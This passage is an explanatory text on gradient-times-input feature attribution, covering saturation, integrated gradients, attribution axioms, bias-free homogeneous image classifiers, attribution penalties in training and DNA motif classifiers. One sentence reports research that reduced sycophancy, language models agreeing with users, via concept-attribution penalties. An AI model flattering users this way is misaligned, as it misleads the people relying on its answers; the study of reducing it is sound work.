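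In a network that screens molecules for drug discovery, the output was flat over only the last tenth of the path. That is still enough to make gradient times input unreliable, because it uses only the gradient at the end of the path.

Good networks saturate even though flat gradients hinder training. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients for important features become flat only after the network has learned those features well, when the input is far from the boundary between classes. If they are right, gradient times input will tend to do worst on the network's most confident predictions.

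### How integrated gradients repairs the failure

Saturation was the motive for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path to the input, including the steep part. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the derivative is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. For min(x, 5) at x = 8, an example from the blog post, the score is 8 × 5/8 = 5. Gradient times input gives zero in both cases.

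For the fireboat, the gradients of the darkest images highlighted the boat and its spout of water. As the brightness increased, the surroundings became more important, but by then the gradients were too small to affect the average much.

Whether this average explains the original photograph is debatable. If the probability is nearly at its final level by α = 0.2, nearly all of the total comes from images with less than a fifth of the original brightness. The map then mostly shows how the network recognises a very dark fireboat. Sundararajan and colleagues reply that the network should be robust to changes in brightness, since its training set presumably included some dark images. They also speculate that gradually brightening an image switches on the units that contribute to the prediction, so the path covers most of what the network does. Neither argument rules out that the network relies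 on different details at full brightness.

They tested integrated gradients in two ways. On 150 photographs, they blacked out the top-ranked 10% of pixels, and the score fell further when the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients than by the plain gradient. On 100 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the box in 82 cases, and the share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average across all 100. But integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values and the plain gradient does not, so the multiplication may explain some of the improvement. The patch test by Hesse and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it includes gradient times input. Integrated gradients did better than gradient times input on that test, so averaging did help, although neither method did well.

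### What the extra gradient calls buy

The approximation to integrated gradients uses equally spaced samples, the last of which is the input itself, so with one sample it reduces to gradient times input. For x² at x = 3, the approximation gives 18 with one sample, 9.9 with ten and 9.09 with a hundred. The correct value is 9.

Saturation requires more samples, because some must fall in the steep part of the path. The blog post's code uses 50 by default, and for the fireboat only about ten are at α = 0.2 or below. This helps explain the usual range of 20 to 300 gradient calls. Certain networks without biases need only one, because their gradient is the same along the whole path.

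The choice of samples matters as well as their number. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the trapezoidal rule gave much better accuracy with fewer samples. This rule adds the gradient at the baseline and gives each end point half weight. With a single step, it gives the mean in the last column of the table of three functions. It is exact for x² and x_1·x_2 because their gradients change at a constant rate along the path. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), it is correct only because the bend happens to lie exactly halfway along the path.

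### Which axioms gradient times input breaks

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the flat-function example into an axiom, which they call Sensitivity(a). If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. This is weaker than Ancona and colleagues' Sensitivity-1, which also requires the score to have the right size. Completeness implies Sensitivity(a), because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole change in output.

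The fireboat example violates completeness. Strictly speaking, it does not violate Sensitivity(a), because many pixels differ from black and the scores are tiny rather than zero. Sensitivity(a) is useful for ruling out a method with a one-line counterexample, but satisfying it guarantees little, since even a score of 0.000001 is enough.

Their other main axiom is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Gradient times input satisfies it wherever the derivatives exist, because they depend only on the function. They give this pair of networks as an example:

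f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

These agree everywhere. If x_1 is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal, and otherwise neither is positive, so both outputs are zero. At (3, 1) both outputs are 1, but not every method gives the two networks the same scores:

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
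| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, biases left out of the denominator | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

DeepLIFT and LRP multiply average slopes layer by layer. Average slopes do not obey the chain rule in general, so the result can depend on how the function is split into layers. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore count both methods as violating the axiom, although the version of LRP that matches gradient times input satisfies it.

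They discuss three more axioms. A feature that never affects the output must get a score of zero, the scores for a weighted sum of two networks must be the same weighted sum of their scores, and two interchangeable features with equal values must get equal scores. Gradient times input satisfies all three because derivatives do. Of the requirements listed, it fails only completeness and Sensitivity(a), which completeness implies.

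"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" cites a theorem by Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, that only path methods satisfy completeness together with implementation invariance and the first two of these further axioms. Path methods add up derivatives along some path from baseline to input. The paper then proves that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally.

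Other complete methods are also reasonable, since an average over several paths can satisfy the same axioms as integrated gradients. One example is the Shapley value, which adds the features one at a time and averages over every possible order. If a model outputs the smaller of x_1 and x_2, then at (1, 3) integrated gradients gives x_1 the whole output of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is somewhat subjective.

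### Gradient times input among fourteen methods

A Taylor expansion can also serve to compare attribution methods. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the network around the baseline and sort the terms into two kinds. Terms with a single feature, such as x_1 or x_1², are independent effects, and terms with several features, such as x_1·x_2, are interaction effects. They then describe each method by how it divides these terms among the features, and propose three principles:

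- The method should cover nearly all the terms of the expansion.
- It should give no part of a term to a feature that does not appear in it.
- The shares of each term should add up to the whole term.

They classify gradient times input as a method that keeps the first-order term of each feature and ignores everything else, including all interactions. It therefore fails the first principle and passes the other two. LRP with a small ε and Grad-CAM, a method for the later layers of image networks, fall into the same group. Occlusion fails the third principle because it assigns the full value of every interaction to each feature involved. Six methods pass all three, among them integrated gradients, the Shapley value and DeepLIFT.

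The classification of gradient times input is misleading, because the proof behind it expands the function around the input, whereas the classification of occlusion and integrated gradients uses an expansion around the baseline. One of their own examples shows the difference. A model recognises a study room with the function

F = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three present, the derivative with respect to "book" is 3 + 2 = 5, so gradient times input gives the book a score of 5. This includes the whole interaction, exactly as occlusion does. The book's first-order term around the baseline is only 3.

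Using the baseline expansion for every method gives a more consistent comparison. Differentiating x_1² gives 2·x_1, and multiplying by x_1 gives 2·x_1², so gradient times input counts each term as many times as the feature's exponent. For the term x_1²·x_2·x_3², another of their examples, the shares with a zero baseline are:

| Method | Share to x_1 | Share to x_2 | Share to x_3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
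| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

By this accounting, gradient times input includes every term, but it fails the third principle because it counts each kth-order term k times. It correctly counts first-order terms once, but it counts second-order terms twice, and so on.

Overcounting can also make a score too small, because terms of different orders can have opposite signs. The function 1 − e^(−x), which levels off at 1, has the expansion x − x²/2 + x³/6 − …. Gradient times input counts the second term twice, the third three times and so on, which gives a score of x·e^(−x). At x = 5, the output is 0.993 but the score is 0.034.

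Deng and colleagues also checked their principles against two existing tests. On small networks trained on handwritten digits, methods that satisfy all three principles usually predicted the effects of changing the input more accurately. These methods were only slightly better on average at locating objects in photographs. Deng and colleagues caution that a method can satisfy all three and still not be ideal.

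## Image classifiers without biases: the homogeneity argument

Gradient times input counts a kth-order term k times. If a model mixes terms of different orders, there is no simple way to correct for this. But if all the terms have the same order k, the scores add up to exactly k times the output, and dividing them by k makes them add up to the output. Such functions are called homogeneous, and many image classifiers become homogeneous when their designers leave out the biases.

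### Euler's theorem

A function F is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying the input by any positive number a multiplies the output by a to the power k:

F(a·x) = a^k · F(x)

The area of a rectangle, x_1·x_2, has degree 2, because doubling both sides quadruples it. A linear model without an intercept has degree 1.

To find out what this means for the scores, hold x fixed and differentiate both sides with respect to a. On the left, feature i of the scaled input changes at the rate x_i, so the chain rule multiplies each derivative by x_i and adds up the results:

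∇F(a·x)·x = k · a^(k−1) · F(x)

Setting a = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

∇F(x)·x = k · F(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient times input scores. This is why the two scores for x_1·x_2 at (2, 5) added up to 20, twice the output.

A function can be homogeneous of degree 1 without being linear. *Learning Gradients of Homogeneous Functions* (Gowda, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) discusses a search that returns the largest dot product between a query and any vector in a database. The winning vector changes with the query, so the function is not linear, but doubling the query doubles the output. The gradient is the winning vector, so gradient times input returns the individual terms of the winning dot product, which add up to the output.

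Euler's theorem concerns only the total. For the individual scores, we differentiate the definition of homogeneity with respect to x_i instead. This shows that the derivative at a·x is a^(k−1) times the derivative at x. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, substitute this into integrated gradients with a zero baseline:

R_i = x_i · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (α·x) dα

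= x_i · ∂F/∂x_i (x) · ∫₀¹ α^(k−1) dα

= (1/k) · x_i · ∂F/∂x_i (x)

So for each feature, integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by k. This is why gradient times input gave 18 for x² at 3 and integrated gradients gave 9. For degree 1, the two methods are identical because the gradient is the same all the way from zero to the input. Gradient times input then satisfies completeness and Sensitivity(a), the two axioms it otherwise breaks.

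### Which networks qualify

A network has degree 1 if each of its layers does, because every layer then passes the factor a on to the next. The usual parts of an image classifier meet this condition:

- Linear and convolutional layers multiply their input by a fixed matrix, so scaling the input scales the output.
- A ReLU keeps the same units active, because a positive factor never changes a number's sign. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, qualifies for the same reason.
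- Average pooling is linear.
- Max pooling selects the same unit before and after scaling, because the order of the values does not change.
- A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, and the sum of two functions of degree 1 also has degree 1.

A bias is the one common part that breaks homogeneity. If a layer computes W·z + b, scaling z by a gives a·W·z + b, which leaves b unscaled. Setting every bias to zero is therefore enough to make a network built from these layers homogeneous. This applies to AlexNet and VGG, two older families of image classifiers.

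The full-gradient equation, which *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) confirms numerically up to rounding error, gives part of the same result. Without bias scores, the gradient times input scores must add up to the whole output, which is the completeness property. The equation doesn't show that each score matches integrated gradients, but homogeneity does.

The homogeneity argument does not apply to layers that multiply two parts of the network together, because their degrees of homogeneity add up. *LibraGrad* (2024) shows that if two functions each have complete scores once biases are included, the scores for their product add up to twice the output. It restores completeness by giving the two gradient paths weights that add up to 1. The argument also does not apply to batch normalisation, whose stored averages act as biases, or to the normalisation layers of language models, which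 break homogeneity in a different way. Nor does it apply to the softmax, so F must be a logit.

### The small network without its biases

Dropping the biases from the small ReLU network leaves

h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)

h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − 2·x_2)

h_3 = ReLU(−x_1 + x_2)

F = 3·h_1 + 2·h_2 − h_3

At (3, 1) the hidden units output 4, 1 and 0, so F = 12 + 2 − 0 = 14. The first two units are active, as they were with biases, so the gradient is still (5, −1) and the scores are still 15 and −1. The scores now add up to the output. Since F is 0 at (0, 0), they also add up to the change from the baseline.

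The boundaries between linear regions now all pass through the origin, and the regions are six wedges. The straight line from the origin to the input stays inside one wedge, so integrated gradients can be computed here from a single gradient.

Setting a single feature to zero can still cross a boundary. As x_1 falls from 3 to 0, the second unit switches off at x_1 = 2 and the third switches on at x_1 = 1. The output falls by 5, then by 3, then by 4. That makes 12 in total, but the score is 15. Homogeneity gives completeness but not exact removal effects, and different methods can still disagree:

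| Method | x_1 | x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input and integrated gradients | 15 | −1 | 14 |
| Occlusion: remove one feature from the input | 12 | −1 | 11 |
| Insertion: add one feature to the all-zero input | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| Shapley value: average over both orders of adding the features | 13.5 | 0.5 | 14 |

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026), which attributes outputs to concepts instead of input features, likewise finds that insertion, occlusion and gradient times input may differ unless the function is linear plus a constant. The Shapley value is also complete on the small network but gives x_2 the opposite sign, so completeness does not determine the scores even for a network this small.

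A single feature can still be saturated in a network without biases. For example, such a network can compute the smaller of two numbers as x_1 − ReLU(x_1 − x_2). At (1, 3), both gradient times input and integrated gradients give x_2 a score of zero, although setting x_2 to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Homogeneity does rule out saturation along the path from black to the full image, the problem in the fireboat photograph. If black pixels have the value zero, a bias-free classifier's logits are exactly proportional to brightness, so they cannot level off, although the probability still can. For example, if two classes have logits 10 apart at full brightness, the more likely one has a probability of 0.99995. At 30% brightness, the gap is 3 and the probability is still 0.95.

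Scaling an image multiplies all the logits of a bias-free classifier by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. Hesse and colleagues confirmed this by reducing the contrast of ImageNet photographs. AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply, while that of its bias-free version did not change.

### Results on ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues tested whether image classifiers need biases to be accurate. They trained three classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases, and measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest logits. They also measured how far each gradient times input score was from the integrated gradients score, as a percentage of the latter, and averaged this over features and images.

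| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Difference from integrated gradients with biases | Difference from integrated gradients without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences in the last column come from approximating the integral. With biases, the differences are so large that, on this measure, gradient times input was barely closer to integrated gradients than a map of all zeros, which would differ by exactly 100%. However, the measure gives a lot of weight to pixels whose integrated gradients score is close to zero, where a small absolute gap becomes a large percentage.

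Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal and suggest that the networks may learn to replace the biases with some kind of averaging across a layer. "Marginal" seems right for VGG16 but a little generous for ResNet-50, whose top-5 error rate rose by about a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%. In the 2024 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, ResNet-50 has a top-1 accuracy of 75.81% without batch normalisation and 73.51% when it also lacks the remaining biases.

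They also tested the maps on the bias-free AlexNet by gradually replacing pixels with those from a blurred copy of the image. With a good map, the logit and the accuracy should stay high when the lowest-ranked pixels are replaced first, and the accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first. One rival method was expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that draws its baselines and path points at random, so even a single gradient call gives a rough estimate.

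| Method | Gradient calls | Logit, lowest-ranked pixels first (higher is better) | Accuracy, lowest-ranked pixels first (higher is better) | Accuracy, highest-ranked pixels first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 7.38 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 128 | 7.38 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 5.41 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 3.87 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
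| Random scores | 0 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

One gradient call does as well as 128, as the theorem guarantees. The comparison with the other one-call methods is more informative, and gradient times input beats them in every column but the last. The test leaves out gradient times input on the ordinary AlexNet, so it does not measure how much removing the biases improved the maps. Rankings from such tests can also depend on what replaces the masked pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and found that the ranking changed considerably with the replacement.

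### Does completeness improve the maps?

The patch test from the 2024 benchmark gives better evidence, since it compares networks with and without biases. On ResNet-50, removing batch normalisation improved the result for every method examined, and removing the remaining biases improved it again for almost all of them. VGG-16 showed a similar pattern. The theorem does not imply these improvements, because homogeneity does not guarantee correct scores for single patches. The reason removing batch normalisation helped is less clear. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either the biases it contains or the normalisation itself could be the cause.

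Grabska-Barwińska had reached a less favourable conclusion in 2020. She gradually reduced the biases of trained networks to zero and fine-tuned the networks to match their original outputs. VGG-16 recovered all of its performance, and a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation recovered more than 99%. Before this change, the ResNet-50's scores for the gazelle photograph often had a negative total. Afterwards, they summed to 20.2 in every layer, exactly the logit. This follows from homogeneity, because the part of the network above any layer is itself a bias-free network.

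The signed maps from this ResNet-50 were more accurate than before, but maps of absolute values improved little, and the best of them did not improve at all. She concluded that completeness is not essential for a useful explanation.

She attributes the signs to biases, which let a unit carry positive information with a negative weight. For example, 5 − ReLU(5 − x) returns x when x is between 0 and 5. At x = 2, the hidden unit outputs 3 and gets a score of −3, even though the quantity it carries is positive, and the output bias of 5 brings the total to 2. Without biases, the hidden unit becomes ReLU(−x), which is zero for every positive x, so the network cannot use this arrangement. If she is right, biases mostly disturb the signs of hidden-layer scores, which a map of absolute values ignores.

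### Penalising attributions during training

The difference between one gradient call and 128 hardly matters for a single photograph, but it matters much more when attributions are part of training, because every training step has to compute them. Developers include attributions in training to stop a network from relying on the wrong features. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes Liu and Avci's text classifier, which was trained to give known toxic words an attribution of 1 and identity terms 0.

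The usual method adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ · penalty(attributions)

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. In a linear model, the score of a feature is w·x. If the penalty is the square of that score, its derivative with respect to the weight is 2·w·x², so training pushes the weight towards zero, most strongly on examples where the feature is large. In a deep network the score already contains a derivative, so training has to differentiate again, running a backward pass through the backward pass that computed the scores. Integrated gradients multiplies that work by the number of steps. According to Hesse and colleagues, Liu and Avci reported that it made training 30 times slower.

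Penalising the plain gradient takes much less computation, but saturation makes it unreliable. If the output is flat with respect to a feature at the training examples, the penalty is close to zero even when the network depends on that feature. In a network without biases, a single gradient evaluation is enough to compute the integrated gradients scores.

Hesse and colleagues tested this on a health survey of 13,000 people, with a small network that predicted whether each person would be alive ten years later. They drew 200 training sets of 100 people each and used a penalty that encourages the network to rely on only a few of the 118 features. Of the methods that need one gradient call, gradient times input on the bias-free network gave the best predictions. Expected gradients needed about 32 random reference inputs per example to match it, and did slightly better with more.

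They then timed both methods on ResNet-50. One training step took 1.12 seconds for expected gradients with 32 reference inputs and 0.0086 seconds for the bias-free network, a ratio of about 130. Expected gradients also used about 3.5 times as much memory. They write that this would turn days of training into months. The ratio needs some caution because they measured it with two images per step, far fewer than the 256 they used to train the classifiers. They also chose the number of reference inputs for the small survey network, and ResNet-50 might need more or fewer.

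Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used the bias-free ResNet-50 for this reason. They trained networks to keep their positive attributions inside boxes drawn around the objects in photographs. On the VOC dataset, the best bias-free network placed 62.3% of them inside, compared with 55.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50, at almost the same classification performance. Some bias-free networks improved on both measures. A third design, B-cos, placed 71.7% inside the boxes and also classified better. A B-cos network computes each logit as the product of the input and a list of weights that depends on the input, so it also has an exact attribution for every pixel.

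A higher share of attribution inside the box is weak evidence that the network relies on the object, because training optimised that share. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which uses a similar training method, warns that overlap between attributions and a human annotation does not establish what the network causally relies on.

Changing the background is a better test. Rao and colleagues used bird photographs in which every training image shows waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. With boxes on only 1% of the training images, the penalty raised a B-cos network's accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. The penalty therefore reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds, although the network still got nearly half of these images wrong.

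Developers now use attribution penalties on much larger models. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise the squared attribution of a concept inside the network instead of an input feature. A model that screens résumés could then still represent an applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on that concept. They report that the penalty reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. But the bias-free shortcut has not replaced the slower integrated gradients in text models, and *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) still uses integrated gradients in its penalty.

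### What a bias-free network gives up

A bias-free network must output zero when its input is zero. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a problem. For example, suppose a bank wants to approve loans only above a certain income, and income is the network's only input. For positive incomes, the network's output is a fixed number times the income, so it approves everyone or no one.

The health survey may have hidden this problem because its features are one-hot encoded, with a column of 1s and 0s for each possible answer. If every person has exactly one 1 among the columns for a question, adding the same amount to the weights of all those columns adds a constant, just as a bias would. This could be why removing the biases barely changed the network's predictions on the survey. The constant would then be included in the features' scores.

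The baseline also has to be zero, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this can make scores misleading for features close to zero. Removing the biases prevents the manipulation that drew a cat on the explanation of a digit, because that relied on adjusting biases to cancel a shift in the pixels. But someone still has to choose which pixel values count as zero before training, and in a bias-free network this choice affects the predictions as well as the explanations.

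Finally, the method does not work on every network. These experiments use a ResNet-50 variant designed to train without normalisation layers, because removing the ordinary biases from the standard version would still leave the biases in its batch normalisation layers. A trained network with biases also needs retraining or fine-tuning without them first, and the scores then explain the new network, which may use different features from the old one. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking whether a particular model can do without its biases before relying on the method.

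## A DNA sequence classifier: inputs that are either present or absent

Neural networks for DNA usually take one-hot encoded input, as the health survey network did. A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and each position becomes four features, one per letter. The feature for the letter at that position is 1 and the other three are 0, so A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). A sequence of 200 letters has 800 features, of which 200 are 1.

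Multiplying the gradient by a one-hot input keeps the derivative for the letter present at each position and sets the other three scores to zero. That derivative describes the effect of slightly reducing the letter's input from 1, but a letter in DNA is either present or absent. The scores are therefore right only if the tangent is accurate all the way from 1 to 0.

### A pattern that gradient times input missed

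Cells regulate their genes partly through proteins that bind to DNA at short patterns of letters called motifs. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues created an artificial motif-finding task. Each sequence had 200 letters, most of them random. Sequences in the positive class contained both GATA and CAGATG, while those in the negative class contained only one of the two, once or twice. Detecting a single pattern is therefore not enough to classify a sequence.

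They trained a convolutional network that slides 20 filters, each 15 letters long, along the sequence. Its area under the ROC curve (auROC) was 0.907, so it ranked a random positive sequence above a random negative one about 91% of the time. Most of its errors involved patterns that had arisen by chance in the random letters. GATA, for example, is so short that about 54% of random 200-letter sequences contain it if all four letters are equally common.

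They then plotted the scores along a correctly classified sequence. DeepLIFT gave large scores to both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA. A score of zero was defensible for the saturated functions in which either feature was enough, but here both patterns are necessary. If the network has learned the task, destroying the only GATA in a positive sequence should lower the network's output.

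The evidence for this failure is a plot, not a count over many sequences. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from DeepLIFT itself. Shrikumar and colleagues adjusted the first layer's weights before running DeepLIFT, but they don't say whether they did the same for gradient times input, whose scores can change considerably with this adjustment.

### What DeepLIFT compares

DeepLIFT calls the baseline the reference, and each unit's value there its reference activation. As on the small ReLU network, it uses the average slope between the reference and the input in place of a ReLU's derivative. The function F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2) at (1, 1) shows how this recovers a signal that a zero gradient hides:

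1. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0.
2. The ratio of these two changes, called the multiplier, is −1 / −2 = ½, whereas the ReLU's derivative is 0.
3. The other multipliers on the route from x_1 to the output are the weights, −1 and −1. The product of all three is ½.
4. Multiplying by the distance of x_1 from its reference, which is 1, gives a score of ½.

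By symmetry, x_2 also gets ½, and the scores add up to the full change in the output. The inactive ReLU can pass a signal back because it was active at the reference. In a larger network, DeepLIFT adds up the products along all paths, as backpropagation does with derivatives.

A reference also removes sudden jumps in the scores. For ReLU(x − 10), the output at x = 9.9 is 0, and gradient times input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but x gets a score of 10.1 and the bias gets −10. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives x a score of 0.1 at x = 10.1.

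In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) found such jumps in a second DNA simulation. They inserted motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, and trained a network with separate outputs for "both present", "GATA1 present" and "TAL1 present". The gradient times input scores for TAL1 rose abruptly once a stretch of DNA resembled the motif closely enough, but differed little between good matches and better ones. A CAGTTG that occurred by chance, a weak match to CAGATG, could therefore get too high a score.

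### When both patterns are necessary

In the 2017 simulation, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the version of DeepLIFT just described all sometimes gave strong TAL1 matches a total score of zero or less on the output for "both present". Using a reference is therefore not enough to find every pattern the network needs.

The earlier network that outputs the smaller of two numbers shows why. Let g be the evidence for GATA1 and t the evidence for TAL1, so that the output is g − ReLU(g − t). At g = 3 and t = 2, the output is 2. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both attribute all of it to t, although setting g to zero would lower the output to 0. DeepLIFT does the same, because the ReLU's slope is 1 all the way from the reference to the input.

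Shrikumar and colleagues address this with a rule they call RevealCancel. It separates the positive and negative inputs to the ReLU, here 3 from g and −2 from t, and averages the effect of adding each one first and adding it second:

- Adding g first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3, and adding it second raises it from 0 to 1. The average is 2.
- Adding t first has no effect, and adding it second lowers the ReLU's output from 3 to 1. The average is −1.

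The network subtracts the ReLU's output from g, so g gets 3 − 2 = 1 and t gets 0 − (−1) = 1. With this rule, DeepLIFT always gave strong TAL1 matches a positive score in sequences with both motifs. However, the rule can also give scores to noise that never activates a unit. In the DNA network, using it only in the last layer gave cleaner results.

One can also test a network for known motifs without an attribution method. *inMOTIFin* (2025), a paper on software for simulating DNA, describes a similar classifier for GATA and TAL motifs. The researchers inserted the motifs into 1,000 background sequences and measured how each output changed. This measures a motif's effect directly, but it requires knowing which motif to insert.

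### A constant that no DNA sequence reveals

One-hot coding creates another problem, which would remain even if the network were linear. As in the health survey, adding a constant c to all four weights at a position has the same effect as adding c to the bias, so subtracting c from the bias cancels the change. The output stays the same for every DNA sequence, but the scores do not:

| Weights for A, C, G, T | Bias | Output with A | Score of A | Output with C | Score of C |
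|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 102, 100, 100, 100 | −100 | 2 | 102 | 0 | 100 |

This resembles the shifted pixel scale, except that here the inputs do not change. The three models give identical outputs on real DNA and differ only on inputs that are not DNA, such as a position with no letter, where they output 0, 0.5 and −100. Gradient times input implicitly uses that empty position as its baseline, so its scores depend on behaviour that the training data did not constrain.

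The remedy is to subtract the mean over the four letters, which turns every row of the table into the second one. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues recommended doing this to the first layer's weights, and this was the adjustment they made before running DeepLIFT. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, apply it to the gradient instead:

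corrected derivative for a letter = its derivative − mean of the four derivatives at that position

The two corrections give the same gradient times input scores, because the gradient at the input is a weighted sum of the first layer's weights. The second is more convenient, since it takes one line of code and works on a network that someone else trained. It also works for proteins, with 20 amino acids in place of the four DNA letters.

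Majdandzic and colleagues justify the correction geometrically. Every valid input lies on the flat surface where the four features add up to 1. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to this surface and leaves the part along it. The gradient (2, 0, 0, 0) makes an angle of 30° with the surface. In the networks they examined, the angle exceeded 30° at about 20–40% of positions, 45° at 10–20% and 60° at 5–15%.

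For comparison, a gradient pointing in a random direction would exceed these angles about 39%, 18% and 6% of the time. The perpendicular part is therefore about as large as we would expect if training did little to control it. Majdandzic and colleagues also found that it grew when they started training from larger random weights, which suggests that some of it is left over from the start of training.

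To measure the benefit, the researchers trained several convolutional networks, 50 times each, on artificial sequences with known motif positions. The correction brought the maps closer to the true positions for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and two other methods. They describe the improvement as consistent and substantial, but show its size only in plots. The evidence from real DNA is weaker, because nobody knows the true importance of each letter. The corrected maps look cleaner, but in three of the analyses the researchers deliberately chose examples where the correction gave a compelling picture.

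They recommend always applying the correction. This seems right even if the gains are often small, since the correction removes only a quantity that has no bearing on any DNA sequence. But it does not make the rest of the gradient, the part along the surface, reliable, because that part describes mixtures, such as nine tenths of an A and one tenth of a C, and the training data contain only whole letters.

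### Every mutation from one backward pass

Geneticists often want to know how a mutation would affect a prediction. In silico mutagenesis measures this by changing one letter at a time and running the network again. Each position has three alternative letters, so a sequence of 200 letters takes 600 forward passes, plus one for the original.

The gradient provides an estimate of all 600 effects at once. Replacing an A with a C moves the feature for A from 1 to 0 and the feature for C from 0 to 1, so the tangent predicts

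F(with C) − F(with A) ≈ ∂F/∂x_C − ∂F/∂x_A

This uses the derivatives for absent letters, which gradient times input discards. The arbitrary constant cancels in the subtraction. In all three rows of the table, the predicted effect of replacing A with C is −2, which is correct.

Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) use the same formula in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* to explain what a mean-corrected score represents. The score is the estimated average fall in the output when a randomly chosen letter, possibly the same one, replaces the present letter. In the table, replacing A lowers the output by 2 in three of the four cases, so the average fall is 1.5.

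They tested the estimate on a network that reads 251 letters and predicts how accessible that stretch of DNA is in 81 types of mouse immune cell. Over 9,158 stretches from a chromosome that they had kept out of training, the correlation between estimated and actual mutation effects averaged 0.7, consistently higher than for the uncorrected gradient. The time saved grew quickly with the length of the sequence:

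| Letters per sequence | Full mutagenesis, ten sequences | Estimate, ten sequences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 3.29 s | 0.13 s | 25 |
| 1,000 | 22.41 s | 0.15 s | 149 |
| 5,000 | 238.41 s | 0.23 s | 1,037 |
| 20,000 | 6,126.65 s | 0.75 s | 8,169 |

The ratios are smaller than the number of forward passes avoided because the graphics processor ran 20 mutated sequences at a time. An alternative program, Yuzu, computes the exact effects five to ten times faster than ordinary mutagenesis, but Sasse and colleagues could not run it on sequences longer than 2,000 letters.

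Whether a correlation of 0.7 is good enough depends on the purpose. When the researchers trained the same network again from different random weights, the actual mutation effects in the two versions correlated at only 0.58, so they argue that the estimate's error is within the model's uncertainty. This is a fair point for a biologist, who uses the network only to learn about the cell. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what one particular network computes, because a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation in the actual effects.

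The estimate also became less accurate late in training. The correlation peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the data, then fell to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network's predictions were best. Sasse and colleagues suggest that the network first learns effects that add up and later learns interactions between letters, which a tangent cannot represent. The correlation also depended on the choice of nonlinearity. It was 0.61 with ReLUs throughout, although the predictions were no worse.

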